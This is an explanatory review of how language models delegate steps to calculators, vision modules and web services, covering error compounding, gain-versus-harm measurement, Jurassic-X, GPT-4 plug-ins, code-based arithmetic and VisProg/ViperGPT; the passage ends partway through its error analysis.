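# Language models that delegate to vision modules, symbolic solvers and web services: what they gain and where they fail

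## How a language model delegates a step, and how to count what it gains and loses

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. On its own, the model only produces text. It cannot look up today's exchange rate or use a calculator to multiply two long numbers. Developers therefore connect language models to other programs, such as calculators, databases, weather services and programs that find objects in photographs. The model writes a request, one of these programs carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as further input. Developers call this tool use, tool calling or function calling, and the main commercial models support it. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design that puts a trained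 "router" in front of a set of specialised programs.

A calculator makes no slips in arithmetic, but the language model has to give it the right numbers. Whenever a model delegates a step, it can pass on the wrong problem, which even a correct program will then solve. A model with a calculator can therefore do worse than the same model without one. Seeing when this happens requires comparing the errors that delegation prevents with the errors it introduces.

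### Planner, module, end-to-end model

A woman eating with three friends in Prague might photograph the bill and ask a phone assistant to add a 10% tip, split the total four ways and give her share in euros. A text-reading program extracts the total, 1,840 Czech koruna, from the photograph. A calculator adds the tip and divides by four, which gives 506 koruna. An exchange-rate service returns the day's rate, say 25 koruna to the euro, and a second call to the calculator gives €20.24.

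The planner is the language model that decides which program to call, what input to give it, and what to do with the result. A module, or tool, is a separate program that the planner can call. The bill example requires all three kinds of module: vision modules, symbolic solvers and web services.

- Perception modules turn an image into text, numbers or a marked-up image. They read print, draw boxes around objects, trace outlines or estimate how far away things are. Most of them are neural networks themselves, so they can be wrong on any given picture.
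- Symbolic modules calculate or search by exact rules. Besides calculators they include programs that check proofs, and planning programs that search for a valid sequence of actions once someone has stated the objects, actions and goals in a formal language such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Their answer is exact for the problem they receive, which may not be the problem the user had.
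- Web services look things up or do things elsewhere: exchange rates, maps, medical literature, bookings. They return whatever their database holds at that moment, and sometimes they are down.

An end-to-end model goes from input to answer at run time without running any other program. Suppose the friend sends her photograph to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and the developer has switched off its tools. The model then has to read the total, do the sums and supply an exchange rate from memory. The run is still end-to-end if the model writes out pages of reasoning before it answers.

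The term "end-to-end" describes how a model runs, not how it was trained. Developers do train models to call tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the training included thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools. The same Claude model still works end-to-end whenever it has no tools or calls none, so one can compare its answers to identical questions with and without modules.

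### One call in six steps

Before any call, the developer writes a tool schema for each module, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Arguments are the exact values that the planner must write into a call, such as two numbers or an object name. The exchange-rate service might take two three-letter currency codes and a date. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the model's input in a syntax that the company trained the model on. They take up room there even when the question doesn't call for a tool.

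The planner first decides whether to call anything. OpenAI leaves this to the model by default, though a developer can force a call or forbid one. The planner may miss a call it needs and answer from memory, for instance by converting koruna at whatever rate its training data contained. It may also make an unnecessary call, which wastes time and money and adds a result to its input that may mislead it. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) also counts it as an error at this step if the planner makes a call with made-up arguments when the user has not given enough information. If the photograph cuts off the bottom of the bill, the assistant should ask for another photograph. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a second decision after the planner writes out a complete call, when a small separate program determines whether to execute it or skip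 it.

The planner next chooses a module, and it can choose the wrong one. For the bill, it might call an object detector, which returns a box around a piece of paper, when it needed the text reader. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks built on real software services, gives the example of searching Wikipedia for a fact that exists only in a private database. Long lists of modules make the choice harder, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn. When a task needs several calls, the planner also has to put them in the right order, since it cannot convert a total that it has not yet read.

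Then the planner writes the arguments, turning loose language into values that must be exactly right. Suppose it misreads the "Kč" on the bill as Swedish kronor and writes the code SEK instead of CZK. SEK is a valid code, so the service accepts it and returns a correct rate for the wrong currency. At 11 kronor to the euro, the friend's share comes to €46. Developers can make the model's calls conform to the schema, but that guarantees only the form of the call, so it wouldn't catch this error. OpenAI therefore advises them to let ordinary code fill in any value that the application already has.

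Execution happens outside the planner. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code or the company's servers run the operation and send back the result. Errors in this step are module errors. Some come with an error message, as when a service reports that it timed out. Others are silent errors, wrong results that arrive in the expected format with no error message. If a text reader misreads a smudged 8 as a 3 and returns 1,340 koruna, that number looks no different from a correct one.

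The planner then reads the result and may misread it. If the service returns 0.04, meaning euros per koruna, the planner might divide by it instead of multiplying and price a dinner at €12,650. That error is easy to catch, but it is hard to catch a value taken from the neighbouring row of a table. The planner also has to interpret error messages. Bandi and colleagues have a label for planners that cannot adapt to them, and give the example of one that repeats the same failing call five times.

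Last, the planner uses the result in its answer, or fails to. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) labels one such failure "evidence returned but unused", meaning that the right figure is in the planner's input but the planner doesn't use it in the answer. The planner can also miscopy the figure. Bandi and colleagues describe a tool that returns a population of 45,000 and an answer that gives 54,000.

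Interface errors are mistakes in writing a module's arguments or reading its result. The module works, but it received the wrong problem or the planner misread its output. These errors matter because making the modules more precise does not remove them.

Finding the step at fault is hard because a mistake in one step often appears as a different mistake in a later one. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore separates the symptom of a failed call from its source. A log may show wrong arguments when the planner chose the wrong module and then filled in arguments that suited that module, or a crash when the module was working but received corrupt arguments. Counting only the last visible error can lead to repairing the wrong part.

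### How errors add up along a chain

Most useful requests take several steps, and the arithmetic of a chain is short. All the figures from here on are illustrations, not measurements. Say that the text reader gets the total right 95% of the time, the planner writes correct arguments 90% of the time, the other modules return a correct result 99% of the time, and the planner reads and reports that result correctly 97% of the time. Then the whole chain succeeds with probability

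0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.82.

Every part is at least 90% accurate, yet nearly one answer in five is wrong. This fall in overall accuracy when each step depends on the steps before it is called error compounding. The product also shows that flawless arguments would raise the chain's accuracy to 91%, while making both the calculator and the exchange-rate service flawless would raise it only to 83%.

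If N steps each succeed independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^N. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, this probability drops below one half at 69 steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives an upper limit of e^(−εN) on the chain's probability of success when each step fails with probability ε. Once the expected number of errors, εN, reaches one, the chain succeeds at most 37% of the time, however the developer divides the work into steps.

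All this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system never recovers from an error, so the answer is right only if every step is right. The second is that errors are independent, so a failure in one step doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. In practice, errors often cluster, because an input such as a blurred photograph is hard for every part of the system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same fair coin. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. The true chance is one half if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

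The margin of error is smaller for the four-step chain. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 81%, if no two errors fall on the same request, to 90%, if every error falls on a request where the arguments were wrong anyway. Even when errors are not independent, the product is exact if each percentage is the step's success rate given that every earlier step succeeded. In practice people tend to measure each part separately, which makes the product a baseline at best. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that long chains of calls did much better than the product predicts, partly because its grading did not check every intermediate step.

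Now add a checker after each step. For the bill, it could add up the individual dishes and compare the sum with the total that the text reader returned. Suppose it catches a fraction d of the errors, never flags a correct step, and triggers one retry, which succeeds with the same probability p as the first attempt. A step then ends up right in two ways: it was right at once (probability p), or it was wrong, the checker caught it and the retry worked (probability (1 − p) × d × p). So p becomes

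p + (1 − p)dp.

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, a checked step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945. A chain of four checked steps succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 66% for four unchecked steps. If the checker caught every error, the chain would succeed 96% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the checker never spoils a correct step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which also subtracts the correct steps that a checker wrongly flags and the retry then spoils. If the checker above also flags one correct step in ten, and the retry spoils half of those, it gains 4.5 percentage points per step from the errors it fixes and loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5 points, from the correct steps it spoils. The net gain is zero, and a checker that wrongly flagged slightly more steps would lower accuracy.

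The value of d is also hard to know in advance. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models checkers that miss the same errors that the system they check tends to make. A second language model that also takes "Kč" for Swedish kronor will approve the €46. The retry has the same weakness, since a text reader that misread the smudge once will probably misread it again. Comparing the total with the sum of the dishes works better because it uses evidence that the first reading did not.

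### Gain and harm

The chain formula estimates how often a system with modules succeeds, but not whether the planner needed them. To find that out, one runs the same model on the same tasks with and without modules and looks at the tasks where the outcome changed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, use this comparison to define gain as the share of all tasks that the planner fails alone but solves with modules, and harm as the share that it solves alone but fails with modules. The net effect of tool access is gain minus harm.

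If a model solves 70% of tasks alone, and its tools repair 40% of its failures and break 10% of its successes, then out of 100 tasks the tools repair 12 of the 30 it fails and break 7 of the 70 it solves. Accuracy rises to 75%. If a stronger model solves 90% alone and both rates stay the same, the tools repair 4 of its 10 failures but break 9 of its 90 successes. Accuracy falls to 85%.

| Out of 100 tasks | Model alone right on 70 | Model alone right on 90 |
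|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with tools | 63 | 81 |
| Wrong alone, right with tools (gain) | 12 | 4 |
| Right alone, wrong with tools (harm) | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong alone, wrong with tools | 18 | 6 |
| Right with tools, in total | 75 | 85 |

Nothing about the tools got worse between the two columns. With a for the model's accuracy alone, r for the fraction of failures that the tools repair and b for the fraction of successes that they break, accuracy with tools is

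a + (1 − a)r − ab,

and the two effects cancel when a = r/(r + b). With r at 40% and b at 10%, that happens at 80%. Below that point the tools help, and above it they hurt. As Ma and colleagues point out, a model that improves on its own leaves a smaller set of failures for any tool to repair, so the gain can shrink even while the tool use gets better.

Gain and harm are both worth knowing, not just the difference between them. A net effect of +5 can come from a gain of 12 and a harm of 7, or from a gain of 5 and no harm, and the first system could improve far more by choosing better when to call a tool. The denominators also matter. "Repairs 40% of failures" and "a gain of 12%" describe the same tools in the first column above, because the first is a share of failures and the second a share of all questions. *VisualNeedle* (2026) reports neither percentage, only counts of questions.

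*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) sorts tasks into the same four groups, but warns that the counts don't distinguish a tool that helped from a tool call that merely accompanied a correct answer. An answer can also change just because the tool schemas are in the input, even if the model makes no call, so Ma and colleagues further split gain and harm by whether the model called a tool.

A model could avoid harm by calling its tools only on tasks that it would otherwise fail. The stronger model in the table would then keep its 90 successes, add the 4 repairs and reach 94% instead of 85%. That 9-point difference depends entirely on the first of the six steps, deciding whether to call a tool.

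## Arithmetic: a trained calculator router, then GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha

When a system with a working calculator gives a wrong answer, the error comes from the planner. Arithmetic therefore makes it possible to test the handover from planner to tool separately from tool errors, such as a text reader's misreadings or a database's outdated entries. AI21 Labs studied the handover this way in 2022 with Jurassic-X, its system based on the MRKL design (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle").

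### Why AI21 put a router in front

Karpas and colleagues gave four reasons for not relying on one large language model. Three of them were that such a model cannot give today's exchange rate because its training text stops at some date, has never seen private data such as a company's client list, and is bad at arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 could add two-digit numbers but confidently produced nonsense for four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues expected bigger models and better training to improve arithmetic, but not to reach "the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s".

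The remaining reason was the cost of adapting a model to new tasks. Developers could fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of one task, but it then lost its versatility, and running a separate giant model for every task was impractical. Training one model on a hundred tasks kept it versatile, but adding another task later could erase what it had learned, so developers would have to retrain it on all 101.

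The MRKL design leaves the large model as it is. A router, itself a specialised neural network, takes each request and sends it to the "expert" module that can best handle it, which might be a smaller language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. The expert's output can be the final answer or can go on to another expert. Karpas and colleagues listed six benefits over a single model that learns many tasks:

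- Safe fallback: when no expert fits, the router sends the request to the general model.
- Extensibility: developers train each expert separately, so adding one doesn't make the others worse. Only the router needs retraining, which is cheap.
- Interpretability: the answer comes with a reason, namely that the calculator returned it.
- Current information, through outside services.
- Private information, through company databases.
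- Compositionality: the system can split a question with several parts among several experts.

Connecting the right module gives the system current and private information. The safe fallback is less certain, because it protects users only if the router recognises that no expert fits. Karpas and colleagues left how a router should choose for a separate discussion. Their experiments instead test the next step, in which the router writes the arguments.

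### Getting the numbers out of the sentence

A calculator needs an operation and exact numbers, which the router has to extract from a sentence. People can ask for 3 − 1 in digits or in words, or describe having three balls and dropping one. Karpas and colleagues wrote that there is "no free lunch" here, because the router needs training to extract the arguments reliably.

The experiments used a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The training method was prompt tuning, a light form of training that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a short string of extra inputs placed before every question. The string was ten tokens long, a token being a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes as a unit. Templates supplied questions such as "How much is 48 plus 12?" The model had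 to produce the operation and the numbers, and a calculator did the rest, so every wrong answer in these tests is an interface error.

The length of the numbers did not matter. Karpas and colleagues trained their system on 40 pairs of one-digit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. It got every addition right and at least 98% of the multiplications at each length. GPT-3, which had to do the adding itself, got every two-digit sum right, but only 80% at three digits, 26% at four and 9% at five, even though its prompts contained solved examples of the same length. The system only had to copy the numbers into a calculator call, which is hardly more difficult with nine digits than with one, whereas adding gets harder with every digit.

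Other changes to the question mattered a great deal.

| Training questions | Test questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as words | Numbers as digits | 99% |
| Numbers as digits | Numbers as words | 16% |
| Addition | Subtraction | 96% |
| Addition | Multiplication | 97% |
| Addition | Division | 48% |
| Multiplication | Division | 26% |
| Subtraction | Division | 18% |
| Division | Multiplication | 23% |
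| One operation, of any kind | "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" | 1% |

A model trained only on digits can copy them, so it has never practised the conversion that "twenty seven plus thirteen" requires. Division transferred badly in both directions, and the results varied widely between training runs. After training on "How much is x over y?", the model correctly answered questions of the form "The ratio of x and y is" 73% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread that wide means some runs were almost perfect and at least one failed on most questions.

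The last row of the table comes from a model trained only on single-operation questions. It scored above 90% on 11 of the 16 kinds of two-operation question, so it could often combine what it had learned, but it failed 99 times in 100 on the kind in that row. For the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8, the right call is 2 + 4 × 8 = 34. A router that wrote (2 + 4) × 8 would get 48, even though the calculator worked correctly. Training on some two-operation questions helped unevenly. Karpas and colleagues split the 29 possible formulas in half ten times, each time training on one half and testing on the other. On average, 22 formulas scored above 90%, but "Sum A and B and multiply by C" scored 29%.

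Giving the same model ten solved examples in the prompt instead of training it worked less well. It still copied digits perfectly at every length, but when the question gave the numbers in words, its accuracy on addition fell to 62% at four digits and to zero at nine digits, where the trained version scored 98%.

The calculator's precision was therefore available only for sentences whose form the training had covered. Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers have to train and test argument extraction separately for each module. They got close to 100% wherever training and test questions came from the same templates, but they had only five templates per operation, and none resembled the dropped ball, their own example of how hard the task is. Their GPT-3 figures came from an earlier publication, so they never compared one model with and without the calculator. They also included no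 questions that could be answered without a calculator. The experiments measure how often the arguments were right, and can't show whether a calculator ever made an answer worse.

### GPT-4 with a maths engine and with Python

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and nine days later announced plug-ins, outside modules that paying ChatGPT users could switch on. GPT-4 wrote the calls itself, so nobody had to train a router for each module. One plug-in connected it to Wolfram Alpha, which combines exact mathematical algorithms with large databases of scientific and general facts. Wolfram Alpha accepts formulas and a limited range of English. Another plug-in, Code Interpreter, let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

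Between June and August 2023 Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, put 105 new science and maths problems to both combinations. The two computer scientists had written the problems themselves, in three sets:

- 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which mostly need school-level science and a fair amount of fiddly calculation.
- 53 "calculation-free" problems, which a person with general knowledge could answer without pencil or paper. Eight of them ask what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse.
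- 20 "motivated numerical" problems, the sort that someone might raise for fun. One asks how big a black hole the earth would make if it collapsed (about 9 millimetres).

With partial credit, GPT-4 scored 8.25 out of 32 on the arbitrary problems with Wolfram Alpha and 10 with Code Interpreter. With the same two tools, it scored 14.3 and 13.8 out of 20 respectively on the motivated problems, and 30.7 and 34.2 out of 53 on the calculation-free problems, where random guessing would earn 22.6. Davis and Aaronson compared this performance to that of a middling undergraduate, but warned that the totals mean little on their own because they had chosen the problems to their own taste. Their findings from reading every transcript are more useful.

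Some failures arose in the exchange between GPT-4 and a working module. One problem asks for the distance, in astronomical units, between two stars of 5 and 10 solar masses that circle each other every four years. (An astronomical unit is roughly the distance from the earth to the sun.) In these units, Kepler's third law gives the cube of the distance as the total mass times the square of the period, or 15 × 16 = 240, so the distance is 6.21. Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in metres, about 930 billion. GPT-4 only needed to divide this by 150 billion, the number of metres in an astronomical unit, but it never got the converted figure in its eight calls to Wolfram Alpha. Davis and Aaronson gave it three quarters of a point.

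Another problem lists eleven items, from the Precambrian to the Gettysburg Address, and asks the model to sort them by starting date. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, got nothing usable, gave up and scored zero. Without plug-ins, GPT-4 can supply that date from memory. With Code Interpreter, it made no calls and scored 0.96. Across the seven sorting problems, the Code Interpreter version made no calls on five and scored 6.2, while the Wolfram Alpha version made calls on six and scored 4.7.

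GPT-4 also failed to call modules that would have helped. In one problem, the task is to find when Jim's savings overtake Joe's. Joe opens an account with $1,000, earns 5% each December and adds $500 every January. Jim starts with $900, earns 10% and adds nothing. Joe is still about $700 ahead at the end of 2051, and Jim leads by about $5,100 a year later. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha wrote a short loop and got the right answer. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter could have run the same loop, but it worked through the years in text and got the answer wrong. GPT-4 made some pointless calls too. It once sent Wolfram Alpha the formula F = m·a, asked for F, and got back "a m".

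Most of the lost points, though, came from misunderstanding the problem or analysing it wrongly, not from the connection to Wolfram Alpha. On the arbitrary problems, the Wolfram Alpha version got no credit for 23 answers, and Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those to such mistakes. For example, Sirius and the sun are 5.6 degrees apart as seen from the star Vega, but GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha answered 0.005 degrees. Both versions did best when a single formula was enough, and did badly on problems that combine several kinds of calculation or that people solve by picturing a scene.

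Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 much stronger, but they ran only a few problems on GPT-4 alone, so they couldn't measure gain or harm. They also reported a contrary result from SciBench, a set of 695 college-level problems from the same summer, mostly taken from textbooks. The SciBench team had GPT models write Wolfram code using its own prompts instead of the official plug-in, and found that the prompts with Wolfram lowered performance. Both studies used the same engine, so the difference may lie in how the two teams connected it or in the problems.

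### The same problems without plug-ins

OpenAI ended support for plug-ins in April 2024. By then GPT-4 could write and run Python without a plug-in, but Davis knew of no remaining way to connect it to Wolfram Alpha. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave it the same problems with no plug-in. The table counts only fully correct answers, so most of its GPT-4 figures are lower than the scores with partial credit.

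| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview, no plug-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

Davis scored the last column a little generously. Twelve of the calculation-free problems name three cities and ask whether a trip through them runs clockwise. He ran only three of these but counted all twelve as right, because o1-preview had found a method that would work on the rest. He also passed two of the arbitrary problems despite flaws that he describes, including an answer to the compound interest problem that was off by one. Without the nine problems he didn't run and the two flawed answers, o1-preview would still have 79. The answers had been on the web for a year, but Davis doubts that this helped much.

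The clockwise problems show how much the planning had improved. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha on all twelve and got five right, one fewer than the average expected from random guessing. With Code Interpreter, it made no calls and got nine right. For each trip that Davis tried, o1-preview wrote down the cities' latitudes and longitudes and applied the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area with a sign that depends on the direction of travel.

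A module could have helped o1-preview on a few problems. One was to count the total lunar eclipses between Jules Verne's death and the first moon landing. The model listed dates that it attributed to a NASA web page, but they bore no relation to NASA's. GPT-4 had failed on this problem with both plug-ins, so access to a database did not guarantee a correct answer. In a long entropy calculation, o1-preview dropped a factor of π² halfway through, an error that a short program would avoid. But most of its errors were in spatial reasoning. For example, it placed astronauts correctly on the near side of the moon but gave the same answers for the far side, from which the earth is never visible.

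Davis's comparison changes both the model and its access to plug-ins, so it can't separate their effects. He did not run GPT-4 alone on all 105 problems, which would have measured what the plug-ins contributed, or o1-preview with Python, which would have measured what o1-preview lost by working without it. His results do show that a stronger model working alone can overtake a weaker one with modules, at least on these problems, and that this took about a year.

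### Exact arithmetic with and without code

Plug-ins disappeared, but models still write programs for a computer to run. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces this practice from two research methods of 2023 to recent models that learn to use an interpreter by reinforcement learning, which rewards them when the final answer is right. For arithmetic, the advantage of running code is exactness. Python can multiply two 50-digit numbers without rounding because its integers have no fixed size. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) locates the risk in the code, because the language model writes it. The model may call a function that doesn't exist, mishandle a boundary case or misunderstand the question. A missing function produces an error message, but the other two mistakes may not.

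Without code, the leading models of 2025 were unreliable even at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and at 20 digits most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong. Two kinds of mistake account for 92% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. In one, the model shifts a number sideways, so the columns no longer line up. In the other, a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10 and the model carries a one when it shouldn't, or fails to carry when it should.

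The carrying errors often behaved as if they were independent. If a model gets each of these borderline columns wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a chain of calls. About one column in five is borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. A model that gets 2% of borderline columns wrong (a made-up figure) would get such a sum right about 67% of the time.

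Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same sums with and without code execution. The version with code execution was the only entry whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining mistakes came from either not calling Python or miscopying the result.

A model can also do exact arithmetic by reasoning for longer, but this takes many more tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, told models not to use tools and tested them on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, with 500 problems for each kind of task. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right, using about 8,700 tokens for each. At its minimal setting it used 21 tokens and got 14.2% right. At the highest setting it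 got 91.4% of divisions right, using about 16,000 tokens for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its largest reasoning budget, got only 42.2% of multiplications right. Kreitner and colleagues could not confirm that the commercial models obeyed the instruction, so they treat these figures as upper limits. A line of Python does the same multiplication exactly, so for GPT-5 at full effort a module would mainly have saved time and money. It would also have raised accuracy on harder tasks, such as computing the standard deviation of at most five numbers, where GPT-5 got 34.4% right after nearly 20,000 tokens each.

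Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "merely crutches", and argue that a model that sends every calculation elsewhere has to stop, write the call and wait for the result. They propose changing how the model takes in numbers instead. Ordinary language models split a long number into several tokens, while their method encodes each number as one token, based on the 64-bit format that computers use for decimals. A small model with this encoding got 97.8% of multiplications and 98.2% of divisions exactly right in a few tokens, compared with 29% and 38% for the same model with ordinary tokens. So far they have shown this only in a 117-million-parameter model that they trained for the purpose.

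Ordinary small models are still poor at multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) reports on five that answered 16,991 multiplications without tools, none larger than three digits by four. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Their wrong answers often looked plausible, and those of Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. Bolton and colleagues point out that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations and still make mistakes.

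Outside such tests, people usually describe a situation rather than type a bare multiplication, so the model has to work out which calculation to do. This was also the hard part for Jurassic-X. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One reasons in plain language, one writes Python, and one writes Lean, a programming language used mainly to check mathematical proofs. On a set of 500 word problems with six-digit numbers, plain reasoning got 38.4% right, Python 95.0% and Lean 94.6%. As the problems grew from two operations to six, plain reasoning fell from 69% to 11%, while Python and Lean both stayed at 86% or above.

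The plain-language baseline was weak. In the main experiment, which compared only Lean with plain-language reasoning, Liu and Ran capped plain-language answers at 256 tokens, a small fraction of what GPT-5 used on one multiplication. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning when they tested larger models without extra training. Code still had the advantage in those tests, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 97.9% of the 2,000 problems right with Lean, more than it did in plain language.

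Liu and Ran varied the length of the numbers separately from the number of operations. At 8 billion parameters, longer numbers made almost no difference to the Lean version, just as nine digits had made none to Jurassic-X. Extra operations reduced accuracy, most of all in small models. With 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy with Lean fell from 86.5% at two operations to 44.0% at four, while the share of programs that ran without an error fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%. Most of the lost answers were therefore silent errors, in which Lean correctly computed an expression that didn't match the story.

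Code did not always improve accuracy, either. On 300 problems from DeepMind Mathematics, an older collection of school-style exercises, the 8-billion-parameter model got 85.7% right in plain language and 80.7% with Lean. About one in ten of its Lean programs failed to run.

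## VisProg and ViperGPT: programs that call vision models

When Liu and Ran's models wrote Lean programs for word problems, the arithmetic was guaranteed to be correct even if the program was wrong. A program that answers questions about photographs has no such guarantee, because some of its functions are vision models, which make mistakes. A wrong answer can come from the program or from any model it calls, and developers need to know which because the two faults need different fixes.

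Two early systems set the pattern for programs that call vision models. Gupta and Kembhavi built VisProg at the Allen Institute for AI and introduced it in *Visual Programming* (2022). Surís, Menon and Vondrick built ViperGPT at Columbia University and described it in *ViperGPT* (2023).

### From a question to a program

VisProg uses GPT-3 as its planner. The prompt contains between 10 and 24 sample instructions, each with a program that a person wrote. GPT-3 follows these examples to write a program for the new question, without seeing the image. Each line of the program names a module, gives its arguments and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. An interpreter then runs the lines in order on the image.

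VisProg has 20 modules. One takes the name of an object, such as "mirror", and returns a box around each match. Another crops the image to a region, and a visual question-answering model answers short questions about a region. Ordinary code does the counting and comparing. To find the colour of the curtain to the right of a mirror, the program locates the mirror, crops the image to the area on its right, and passes the result to the question-answering model with a question about the curtain's colour, so the model doesn't have to identify which curtain the user meant.

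ViperGPT uses Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, as its planner. Codex writes ordinary Python, so its programs can use loops, sorting and conditions. The prompt describes each vision function much as a tool schema would, giving its inputs, outputs and a few examples but not the code behind it.

One of Surís and colleagues' examples uses a photograph of two children and some muffins. The user asks how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, and Codex writes a four-line program.

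| Line | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares the photograph for the vision functions | The whole image |
| 2 | Calls the object detector with the argument "muffin" | 8 regions |
| 3 | Calls the object detector with the argument "kid" | 2 regions |
| 4 | Counts both lists and divides the first count by the second, dropping any remainder | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |

Codex translated "fair" into an equal split, the detector supplied the two lists, and Python did the division. If the detector had missed one muffin, the last line would have divided 7 by 2, dropped the remainder and returned 3 without reporting an error. If it had missed a child, the answer would have been 8. If it had counted nine muffins, the answer would still have been 4, because the division drops the remainder. Python would have stopped with an error only if the detector had found no children, since it cannot divide by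 zero.

A developer can inspect each of these intermediate values. Gupta and Kembhavi used the values from VisProg to improve the instructions they gave it. For example, when the system had to name people in a picture, they changed "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". Such changes raised its score on a naming task from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100, and its accuracy on image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%.

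### Early results, and an attempt to repeat them

GQA is a large set of questions about photographs, many of which take several steps to answer. On a sample of it, VisProg got 50.5% right, while ViLT, the question-answering model inside VisProg, got 47.8% when given the whole question directly. For VisProg's result, GPT-3 wrote five programs per question, each from a different set of examples, and the system took the most common answer. One program per question gave 48.2%, or 50.0% with a hand-picked set of examples. On NLVRv2, where the system judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, VisProg got 62.4%. ViLT got 76.3% after training on that task, whereas VisProg had no such training and its question-answering model handled one photograph at a time.

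ViperGPT did best on RefCOCO, where a system must draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. The score measures how well that box overlaps the correct one. ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 58.6% for the best other system not trained on the task and 94.0% for the best system trained on it. On GQA, ViperGPT got 48.1% right, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone, the vision-language model it calls for simple questions.

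These figures proved hard to reproduce. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, ran ViperGPT's published code on RefCOCO and got 60.5%. They used GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI had discontinued Codex, which may explain part of the gap. The prompt contained 16 examples handwritten for RefCOCO, with hints such as returning the whole person when the phrase describes clothing. Without these examples, the score fell to 46.7%.

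Stanic and colleagues also found two fallbacks in ViperGPT's code. If a program failed to return a box, the system returned an average box, and if a program crashed on a GQA question, the system passed the question to BLIP-2. Some of the answers behind ViperGPT's scores may therefore have come from these fallbacks rather than from its programs.

### Program errors and perception errors

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 VisProg runs for each task. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of samples. On NLVRv2, the question-answering model was the weak point, and they estimated that a better one could raise accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

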